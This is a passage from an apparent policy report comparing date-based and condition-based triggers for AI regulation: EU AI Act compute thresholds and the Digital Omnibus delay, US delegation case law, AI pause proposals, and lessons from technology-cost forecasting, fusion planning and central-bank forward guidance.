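A moving threshold has a more serious problem if a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on its rank. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and another company's model trained with 10^26 is covered. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the 10^26 model becomes exempt, although it is exactly as dangerous as before. A moving threshold suits rules about new and poorly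 understood risks. For a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, a threshold that isn't tied to the largest model is better, and it would probably have to fall over time.

### Who can change the number?

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament or the national governments can block the change, normally within three months. The Commission must change the threshold "when necessary", but the AI Act sets no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary.

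The Commission has not changed the threshold so far. In February 2026, a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Act as amended in July 2026 still uses 10^25, so the Commission began enforcing the rules in August with a number from 2023. The July amendments also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

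California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. An annual report at least makes it awkward for lawmakers to ignore a threshold that no longer works, whereas the Commission can leave its threshold alone without explaining why. But if the Commission decides to act, it can change its threshold within months.

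Neither arrangement guarantees a good threshold. Developers value a stable threshold because they plan training runs and compliance around it, and companies just above it will lobby any official who can change it.

### The Code of Practice and the next risk tier

The EU's Code of Practice works more like a company safety policy. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do, and describe the protections they would need at each tier. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.

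For each of these risks, the developer's safety framework must include "estimates of timelines" for when the developer reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The developer must justify the estimates and state its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may take surveys and pooled forecasts into account. It must give the unredacted framework to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of completing it, and reassess the framework at least every twelve months.

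This lets regulators account for the time it takes to put protections in place. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in nine months but the protections for it take a year, the AI Office can ask about the three-month gap before the developer reaches that tier.

The estimates could still be hard to use. The Code allows either a probability distribution or a range of dates, and nobody can score a range such as "between 2027 and 2029" unless the developer says how confident it is. Each developer also defines its own tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to different abilities. Companies also have a reason to forecast late dates, because early ones invite questions about their protections. METR (2025) includes a section for these estimates in a sample framework that any developer can copy. If developers adopted the same format and the AI Office checked old estimates against what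 happened, the incentive to give late dates would weaken.

### When a law waits for a finding

In the United States, only Congress can make federal law. A federal rule that takes effect when an official finds that AI has reached a certain milestone would therefore raise a constitutional question, because the official might seem to have made the law.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Field v. Clark* in 1892. Congress had exempted sugar, coffee, tea and hides from import duties, but it required the president to end the exemption for any country whose own duties he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Importers argued that Congress had given away its power. The Court held that Congress had already decided what would follow, including the rates of duty, and the president only had to determine whether the triggering event had happened.

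In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court allowed the president more discretion. Congress had let him raise or lower a duty by up to half to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad, and Calvin Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because it gave him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down federal laws for delegating too much to the president in only two cases, both in 1935. One of those laws let the president ban certain shipments of oil but set no standard for when he should.

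A law could require outside testing once the commerce secretary finds that an AI has completed a specified set of month-long projects. That condition would fit *Field* well. A vaguer one, such as AI posing "unacceptable risks", would probably be upheld under *Hampton*, since the Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". Some justices want stricter limits. Neil Gorsuch argued for them in a 2019 dissent, but he still accepted that Congress may make a rule depend on an official's finding of fact. A precisely defined milestone is therefore safer under either view.

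In 1998, the Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. It distinguished *Field* partly because the president in that case had a duty to act once he made the finding. A law is therefore probably safer if it says the rule "shall" take effect after the finding than if it says the official "may" apply it.

In practice, an official who dislikes a rule can avoid making the finding. Companies can also challenge a finding in court, which might delay the rule. Congress could not copy the EU's safeguard, which lets Parliament alone block the Commission's change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing another law. These cases concern Congress, while state constitutions set the limits for California and New York.

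### Proposals to slow AI down

Thresholds decide whom a rule covers. Proposals to pause or slow AI development also need a way to end, and three prominent ones handle this differently:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not before broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
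| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Using a much stronger new model to help build the next one | After perhaps 60 to 90 days |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the first two. Its 2023 letter asked developers to pause immediately for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. No leading company paused. A six-month period is easy to check but unrelated to how long writing the rules would take, and "at least" left open what should happen if they weren't ready.

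In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. This is a good argument against using the pause to experiment on GPT-4, but a weaker one against using it to write rules and set up institutions. That work didn't require a dangerous model, and governments are still doing it in late 2026.

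The ban proposed in the 2025 statement has no end date, so nobody can simply wait for it to expire. But it would be hard to tell when the conditions for lifting it had been met. Scientists rarely agree completely, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they agree enough or how to measure public support. Opponents can reasonably call it a permanent ban. Supporters might accept that, because they think the alternative is building something nobody knows how to control. To enforce the ban, governments would also need a warning sign that a system is approaching superintelligence, because they would have to stop the work before it got there.

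Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a "speed limit" instead of a pause, which he rejects as infeasible and undesirable. Each time a company's new model made a sufficiently large gain in capability, the company would have to wait a fixed period before using that model to improve its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own version, with a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

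A fixed wait has most effect when AI is speeding up its own development. Suppose each model has to help build the next, and that building takes either 60 days or, with much better AI, only 10. The number of generations in a year would be:

| Time to build | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day wait, a sixfold increase in building speed produces only about 50% more generations. The rule would limit the increase without anyone having to forecast when building will speed up.

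It would not limit how much each generation improves, though. A company could try to avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of one large one. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", which could be as hard as defining Anthropic's AI research threshold.

The length of the wait also matters, because evaluators need time to find problems. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic would have fit within a 90-day wait, but a 14-day wait would have ended less than a fifth of the way through it.

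## Why did the EU choose fixed dates over a readiness test for high-risk AI?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems should start some months after it confirmed that companies had the standards and guidance they needed to comply. National governments and the European Parliament replaced this readiness test with fixed dates, mainly because they wanted companies to know in advance when the rules would start. A trigger based on what AI systems can do, rather than on the support available to companies, would face many of the same objections.

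### The rules and the missing standards

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk because of what people use it for, whereas it picks out the most powerful general-purpose models by training compute. High-risk systems fall into two groups, named after the annexes that define them:

- **Annex III** lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students, identifying people from their faces and running critical infrastructure.
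- **Annex I** lists EU product-safety laws. It covers AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, and matters for the product's safety.

Companies that sell these systems must check their training data, document how the systems work, make them robust and allow for human oversight.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start in stages. The bans on a few uses of AI and the duties for general-purpose models came first. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Annex I rules a year later.

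Two years was supposed to be long enough to write technical standards. The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number or a test. Harmonised standards fill in such details, and if a company follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirement. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their method is good enough.

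In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, which would have left companies 15 months to apply them. The bodies missed that date. Their committees work by consensus in a field with few settled testing methods, and they had started work on the standards before negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023.

National governments and the Commission were late too. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from the technology industry association DigitalEurope, points out that several countries were still setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

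### How the readiness test would have worked

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out these steps:

1. The Commission would assess whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines.
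2. If they were, it would adopt a decision confirming this.
3. The rules would apply 6 months after the decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems.
4. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late to matter, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The last step set the backstop dates. Because of the waiting periods, a decision could have brought the Annex III rules forward only if it came before 2 June 2027, and the Annex I rules only if it came before 2 August 2027.

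| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

The test could make the rules start earlier than the backstop dates but never later. The rules would have applied in December 2027 even if nobody had finished a single standard, though people often mistakenly described the proposal as a promise that companies wouldn't face the rules until the standards existed.

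### The case for the test

The Commission defended the test in slides it showed national governments on 15 December, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. It argued mainly that the EU had just tried a fixed date and misjudged how long the preparations would take, so a second fixed date could repeat the mistake. Under the test, the start would depend on progress with the standards, and the backstops would limit the delay.

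The test could also have shortened the delay. Suppose the standards had been ready at the end of 2026 and the Commission had confirmed this on 2 January 2027. The Annex III rules would have started on 2 July 2027, five months before their backstop, and the Annex I rules on 2 January 2028, seven months before theirs. Job applicants and patients would have had the Act's protection months earlier.

An earlier start would also have permanently brought more systems under the rules, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin. A company has to make such a system comply only if it later changes the design significantly, or if the system is for public authorities, which have until August 2030. Under the Commission's proposal, selling one unit before the start date would exempt every later unit of the same design. Spain objected to the exemption and wanted all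 older systems to comply by August 2030.

The readiness test would have given companies at least six months' notice, and they would always have known the latest date the rules could apply. This limited the uncertainty, but what remained mattered more to companies that needed longer than six months to prepare.

### Why governments objected

The governments expressed doubts within two weeks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* that they thought the plan lacked clear criteria and predictability and gave national authorities too small a role. Even some supporters of a delay were worried.

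The criteria were loose because the proposal didn't specify how many standards had to be ready or whether guidelines alone would be enough. The Commission writes the guidelines, so it could have declared the support adequate based largely on its own work. OpenAI was in a similar position when it evaluated its own AI research intern.

Governments would also have had little control over the decision. The Commission argued that it would only be confirming a fact, since the legislators had already decided what would follow from it. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about import duties in *Field v. Clark*. If the decision neither amended nor supplemented the Act, as the Commission's argument implied, it wouldn't be a delegated act, so governments and Parliament couldn't block it as they can block a change to the compute threshold.

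Denmark, which chaired the negotiations in the Council until the end of 2025, asked governments to choose between four options. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025) lists them: back the test as proposed, back it with a stronger role for national governments, prefer a timeline that didn't depend on support measures, or suggest something else. Bulgaria chose the second option, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026).

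The Commission had published no formal comparison of these options. It skipped an impact assessment because it said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Denmark's list shows there was at least one real choice, and an assessment might have estimated how much earlier the test was likely to bring the rules into force. Without one, governments could see the uncertainty the test would cause but had no estimate of its benefit.

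Cyprus took over the chair of the Council of the EU in January 2026. Its first draft dropped the readiness test and used the Commission's two backstop dates as fixed dates. The Council's *Omnibus VII* (2026), which explains that draft, gives the reason as "legal certainty and predictability for the market".

Comments that governments sent in February, collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), show broad support for the change but different reasons and preferences:

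| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Germany | Fixed extension of 12 months for both groups |
| Ireland, Estonia | Fixed extensions, for legal certainty |
| Sweden, Hungary | Support for the two new dates |
| Denmark | Fixed dates, with guidelines at least six months before the rules start |
| Austria | Rules start on the original dates, with penalties delayed |

Germany agreed that harmonised standards were indispensable and said the Commission's idea went in the right direction "in principle". If the readiness test stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for adequate support and a bigger role for national governments, which would police most high-risk systems. Better drafting could have met both demands. For instance, the test could have required that the EU's Official Journal list a standard for each of the Act's main requirements.

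But Germany's preference for a fixed date didn't depend on how the test was drafted, because even a perfectly clear condition would have left companies guessing when it would be met. With a fixed date of 2 December 2027, a company that needs a year to prepare can start on 2 December 2026. Under the test, a decision on 2 January 2027 would have brought the rules into force that July, so the company would have had to start in July 2026, six months before it knew the date. If it started early and the decision never came, it would have spent money on preparations sooner than necessary.

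This objection is strong when preparation takes longer than the notice period. A longer notice period would have weakened it but also used up most of the time the test could save. With 12 months' notice, only a decision before 2 December 2026 could have brought the Annex III rules forward, and that date is less than five months after the amended Act was published.

Both sides appealed to legal certainty. The Commission meant that companies should know what they had to do, which depends on standards and guidance, while most governments meant certainty about the deadline. A fixed date settles only the deadline, and a company that doesn't know which tests are required can still waste a lot of money.

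Austria's suggestion deserved more attention than it seems to have received. The duties would have applied as planned, but at first authorities could have only advised companies and asked them to correct problems, not fined them. The EU had already done something similar for general-purpose models, whose developers had duties from August 2025 but faced Commission enforcement only a year later. Austria's approach would have stopped companies from gaining permanent exemptions during the delay. But it would have put companies under a legal duty before they had the standards, and many national authorities weren't ready to give advice.

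### Parliament, industry and civil society

Parliament, like the Council, preferred fixed dates. Its legal affairs committee rejected the "floating" start dates in a draft opinion, according to VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time*. Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the bill, agreed with the Commission that late standards, guidelines and authorities made a delay necessary. But they wanted the dates written into the law itself, PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reports. The two lead committees approved this position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

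Businesses agreed on a delay but not on its form. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, sets out their positions:

- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the two fixed dates.
- SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date tied to the availability of standards and official guidance.
- The telecommunications groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start one year after the standards were in place.

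Size may explain part of this split. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out its own way of complying, so it benefits most from a firm date, while a small company is more likely to need a standard it can follow. Under both the Commission's proposal and the fixed dates, the rules would eventually start with or without the standards, so neither gave SME United what it wanted. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also backed the link to standards. It adopted its opinion on 18 March, the same day Parliament's committees voted for fixed dates.

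Consumer and campaign groups mostly opposed the delay itself. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on EU policy, both criticised it. They had some reason to prefer the test to the fixed dates, since only the test could have shortened the delay. But defending the test would have meant accepting a postponement they thought was wrong and letting the Commission decide how long it lasted.

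The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of making the Act easier to implement. Their objections, as Niestadt reports them, were to other parts of the package, such as wider permission to process sensitive personal data and the removal of a duty to register some systems.

The test would also have given technology companies that disliked the rules a reason to delay the standards. Employees of technology companies sit on the committees that write them, and finishing early could have brought costly rules into force early. With fixed dates, the rules apply even if the standards are late, so the same companies have a reason to finish the standards in time to use them. The backstops would have limited this problem, since working slowly could have delayed the rules by only a few months, but they wouldn't have removed it.

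### How the fixed dates became law

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). Both had chosen the same two fixed dates, so they already agreed on this point when they began negotiating with each other. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the choice to a shared concern that the Commission's plan would leave people unsure when the rules would take effect.

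The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The increase in abstentions is weak evidence of members' views on the dates, because they were voting on a package that also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent and changed the rules for AI in regulated products. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the law was published in July.

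| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

By turning the backstops into start dates, legislators chose the longest delay the Commission's proposal allowed (16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I). Predictability explains why they wanted a fixed date, but not why they picked the latest one, since a shorter delay would also have given certainty. Germany's 12-month extension, for example, would have started the Annex III rules in August 2027, four months earlier than the final law. Legislators may have chosen the latest dates to allow for further delays to the standards.

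Time pressure probably also favored fixed dates. If the amendments had failed or arrived late, the original Annex III rules would have started on 2 August 2026, and final approval came less than five weeks before that. Keeping the readiness test would have required negotiating its criteria and the governments' role in applying it, while the two backstop dates were already in the Commission's text.

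### What happens if the standards are late again?

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures allowed committees to publish a standard after a successful public consultation and vote, without the usual second vote. The first draft standard reached public consultation that same month. It covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for complying with the Act. The legal presumption applies only once the Commission has listed the finished standard in the Official Journal.

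If the standards arrive and the Commission lists them by the end of 2026, companies will have 11 months before the Annex III rules start. The Commission's proposal treated six months as enough, which would allow the standards to slip another five months, to the start of June 2027. The telecommunications groups asked for a year, so they would consider even 11 months slightly too short.

If the standards are delayed further, the rules will still start on 2 December 2027. The Commission told governments that it would publish guidelines well before then to fill the gap, giving priority to the subjects with the longest delays. It also pointed out that standards are voluntary. Neither answer is very reassuring, because guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law, but following them doesn't create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does. The Commission also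 missed its deadline for publishing the high-risk guidelines, which is a reason not to rely on its schedule.

Denmark and Estonia saw this weakness in February. Denmark wanted the high-risk guidelines available at least six months before the rules started, and Estonia wanted the Commission to provide standards and guidelines before the new deadlines. Both proposals would have kept part of the readiness test, as a duty on the Commission rather than a condition on the start date. The draft they were commenting on had only a sentence in its preamble calling the timely availability of support "important", which Estonia proposed changing to "essential".

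Legislators could also postpone the rules again, so the fixed date gives companies certainty only as long as they believe legislators will keep it. The last postponement took a little over seven months from the Commission's proposal to final approval. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another by about April 2027 for it to pass before December. Some companies may put off preparing in the hope of a second delay, especially since those that were ready for August 2026 gained little. If enough companies wait, their lack of preparation will become an argument for postponing.

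## What happened in other fields that chose between dates and conditions?

People in other fields have tied forecasts and policies to both dates and conditions, and neither has always done better. Forecasts of technology costs are about equally accurate whether they depend on the year or on how much of a product people have made. The US Federal Reserve and Congress replaced dates with conditions in their policies, and the Bank of England, which had not used a date before, set a condition too. All three conditions were gone within three years, for different reasons.

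### Technology costs

The cost of a new technology tends to fall over time, and also as factories make more of it. Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips, ties the fall to time. In its general form, cost drops by the same percentage every year:

y = B e^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit after inflation, t is the time in years, B is a constant, and m sets how fast the cost falls. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, ties the fall to cumulative production. Cost drops by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles:

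y = B x^(−w)

Here x is that total and w sets how fast the cost falls. For space launches, *From Sputnik to Starship* puts w at about 0.34, where x is the total payload sent to space. Each doubling of that total therefore cuts the cost per kilogram by about 21% (1 − 2^−0.34).

Moore's law gives a date-based forecast. Wright's law is more like a milestone-based one, since it gives the cost once production reaches some level, whenever that happens.

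Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested which of the two laws predicts better in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the data up to then, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened. They repeated this from different starting years, for these two laws and three others, which gave them 37,745 forecast errors to analyse.

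Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The two laws perform alike because production of almost every technology in the data grew roughly exponentially. Suppose cumulative production follows x = A e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

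y = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. When Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each technology, it nearly matched the w they had measured directly.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters when production growth changes. A hypothetical battery's cumulative production has doubled every two years, and its cost has fallen 20% with each doubling. Both laws fit this history equally well, and if the pattern continues, both predict that the cost in eight years will be 0.8^4, or 41%, of today's. But if production slows and doubles only every four years, Moore's law still predicts 41%, while Wright's law predicts 0.8^2, or 64%.

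The Second World War provided a better test, because production depended on military needs and did not simply rise with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that general technological progress and production experience both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions. If batteries behave like wartime goods, the answer in the example is between 41% and 64%.

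Tests like these also favour Wright's law by using production figures that a real forecaster wouldn't have. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar test on 51 products and technologies and assumed that the forecaster knew future production. Anyone using Wright's law to predict the cost in 2035 has to forecast production first. They conclude that Moore's law is just as good for predicting the cost in a given year, and more convenient, if business continues as usual. Wright's law is more useful for policy, provided that production causes costs to fall. A government considering subsidies for solar panels wants to know how much the extra production would lower their cost, which Moore's law can't estimate.

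For AI, the closest equivalent to cumulative production is probably training compute. It too has grown exponentially, so forecasts based on the year and on compute will agree until the growth rate changes. They would diverge if a chip shortage, a fall in investment or a legal limit slowed the growth, and those are the cases policymakers most need to understand. A forecaster who expects a milestone in 2029 should therefore say how the date would change if compute grew half as fast.

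Cause and effect are hard to separate in both fields. Higher production can lower costs, but lower costs can also raise production because cheaper products sell more. Similarly, better AI models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. A simple correlation may therefore overstate the effect of extra compute alone.

This research also shows how quickly long-range forecasts get worse. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a steady trend with random shocks. In the simplest version, which Lafond and colleagues set out, the expected squared error of a forecast (measured on the logarithm of cost) is

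K² (τ + τ²/n)

where K² is the variance of the yearly changes, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and n is how many yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, and τ²/n comes from having measured the trend imperfectly. With n = 5, the result is 1.2K² for a forecast one year ahead and 30K² for one ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large. Many AI trends have only a few years of data behind them, and extrapolating them to 2035 involves the same problem.

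Nagy and colleagues expected home solar power to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the 2030 range is nearly thirty times the bottom, even though they had more than thirty years of data.

The formulas apply less well to AI than these lessons do. They predict the cost of something that people already make and can count. An AI milestone is often an ability that no system has yet, and a smooth trend in a measurement doesn't show which point corresponds to that ability. The database also covers only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken records, which leaves out products that failed early.

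### The 1976 fusion plan

In July 1976, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out how the United States could build a demonstration fusion reactor, a power station that would get its energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei. The planners didn't control their own budget, so they drew up five schedules, which they called Logics:

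| Schedule | Funding | Demonstration reactor opens | Cost from 1978 until then (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of research | Possibly never | Not given |
| Logic II | Growing, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but "reasonably limited" | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money is only a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
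| Logic V | All reasonable requests met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logics II, III and IV would have cost about the same in total, because a faster programme has fewer years of running costs. The choice between them was mostly about how soon to spend the money. For the 1982 budget year, for example, Logic III needed $755 million and Logic II needed $403 million.

The dates also depended on how well the research went. The planners intended to rate the physics and engineering of the leading design, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber called a tokamak, as good, fair or poor in 1979. If they then decided to wait until 1983 to choose the next machine, the Logic III reactor would open in 2004 instead of 1998. The plan therefore allowed for a six-year delay even with full funding.

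The government didn't keep to the Logic III budget. The energy crisis passed, and by the mid-1980s fusion no longer seemed urgent. By 1990, the United States had spent about $11 billion on magnetic fusion since the programme began. On the 1976 estimates, a demonstration reactor would have taken about $36 billion (both figures are in 1990 dollars). The country had spent less than a third of that total, and under Logic III it would have spent more than half by then. There was no demonstration reactor in 1998, or in 2005, the last year in the planners' Logic II budget.

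Five schedules, each tied to a funding level, are much harder to remember than a single target year. By 1985, the government's own fusion planners were describing the mid-1970s plan as a plan for a working reactor by 2000. Without the funding condition, the plan sounds like a promise that scientists broke, and it fits the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away.

Fusion's supporters can fairly reply that nobody tested the forecast of a reactor in 1998, because its funding condition was never met. But Philip Tetlock heard similar excuses from experts whose predictions had failed, so we should check the parts of the forecast that we can. The government did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which was due to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982 and did not run on the fuel mixture meant for power stations until December 1993, though tight budgets may explain some of that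 second delay. The plan also called for a decision on the next big tokamak in 1979, before this one had been switched on. That schedule left little time to learn from each machine before starting the next, so even full funding might well not have produced a reactor in 1998.

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI down. If the milestones come late, people may remember the years and forget the condition here too. The best protection is probably to publish several dates side by side, as the fusion planners did. An AI forecaster could give one date for compute that keeps growing at today's rate, one for growth at half that rate and one for no growth. Readers could then see which date applied.

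Telling which row applied would be harder for AI than it was for fusion. Congress funded American fusion research through a public budget, so anyone could compare the funding with the schedules. AI funding comes from many companies, which disclose only part of what they spend and how. So far, AI funding has also mostly exceeded forecasters' expectations, so a shortage of funds has not been a good excuse for a missed date.

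### Interest rates and unemployment

Central banks try to influence the economy by announcing what they expect to do with interest rates, a practice called forward guidance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve had cut its main rate almost to zero and could hardly cut it further. It could still lower the cost of long-term loans by convincing investors that the rate would stay there.

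The Federal Reserve began with dates. In August 2011, it said that its benchmark interest rate would probably stay near zero until at least mid-2013, and it later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Each extension could mean that the Federal Reserve had decided to do more to help the economy, or only that it had become more pessimistic, and investors should react quite differently to each.

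On 12 December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as all of these held:

- Unemployment was above 6.5%.
- Its forecast for inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%.
- People's longer-term expectations of inflation were stable.

The committee that sets the rate regarded these thresholds as consistent with the date it had been using, so the change was meant to affect only the form of its guidance. The advantage was that if the economy weakened and unemployment stayed high, investors would expect low rates to last longer without the Federal Reserve having to announce another date.

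Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told reporters that the committee would consider raising interest rates when unemployment fell to 6.5% (The Washington Times, 2012). The increase would not be automatic, because officials would also look at other evidence about jobs, inflation and financial markets.

The Bank of England followed in August 2013. It said that it would not think about raising its rate until unemployment had fallen to 7%, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. Both thresholds arrived much sooner than the banks had forecast:

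| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment when it set the threshold | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When it expected to get there | 2015 | 2016 |
| When unemployment fell below the threshold | April 2014 | Early 2014 |
| When it dropped the threshold | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First increase in the rate | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The American forecast in the table comes from the Federal Reserve's projections, which MReport (2012) covered the same day. The Bank of England's error was larger. It expected to wait about three years, but British unemployment fell to 7.1% within months because employers hired many more people than the Bank had predicted.

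Neither bank raised its rate when unemployment reached the threshold. Wages were growing slowly and inflation was not a threat, so an increase would have held back the recovery for little benefit. Both went back to judging the economy from a wide range of evidence, and the Bank of England's next rate change, in August 2016, was a cut.

The Federal Reserve's forecast of the date, by contrast, turned out well. In December 2012, 13 of its 19 policymakers expected the first rate increase to come in 2015, according to a chart from the Federal Reserve (2012). It came in December 2015, but they had misjudged what unemployment would be by then. Unemployment had fallen partly because people had stopped looking for work, so 6.5% unemployment was a weaker sign of a healthy economy than they had expected.

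This is only modest evidence in favour of dates. The policymakers were forecasting their own decision, which is much easier than forecasting something they don't control. The increase also came in December 2015, so a short delay would have moved it into 2016, which only one of the 19 had predicted.

AI thresholds could easily fail the way the unemployment thresholds did. Each bank used unemployment, which was easy to observe, as a proxy for when the economy no longer needed help, which was not. Unemployment then fell while the economy still needed help. There was a similar gap between test results and practical benefit in AI. OpenAI's o3 matched leading virologists on a written test years before most experts expected it, but a later trial found no measurable benefit for novices in a laboratory.

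Both banks avoided a mistake because they had promised only to reconsider their interest rates at the threshold. If the Federal Reserve had promised to raise its rate when unemployment fell to 6.5%, it would have had to act about twenty months earlier than it did. This supports Sarma and colleagues' advice to use AI milestones to prompt a review instead of an automatic response.

But that advice is safer for a central bank than for an AI company. A central bank gains little by pretending that a threshold doesn't matter, whereas a company that has just built a valuable model has a strong reason to conclude that its threshold was badly chosen. A central bank can also easily change an interest rate at its next meeting, but a company that decides a threshold was a false alarm and releases the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back. So it would make sense to let the review delay a protective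 measure only if someone other than the company conducts the review.

Unemployment is also measured more reliably than AI ability has been so far. Government statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month using a stable method, and the banks have no say in the result. Even with data that good, the two banks, which are among the world's best-staffed forecasting institutions, were wrong by a year or more about when the rate would move by about one percentage point. Forecasts of when AI will reach a capability threshold are unlikely to be more reliable.

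### Tax credits for clean electricity

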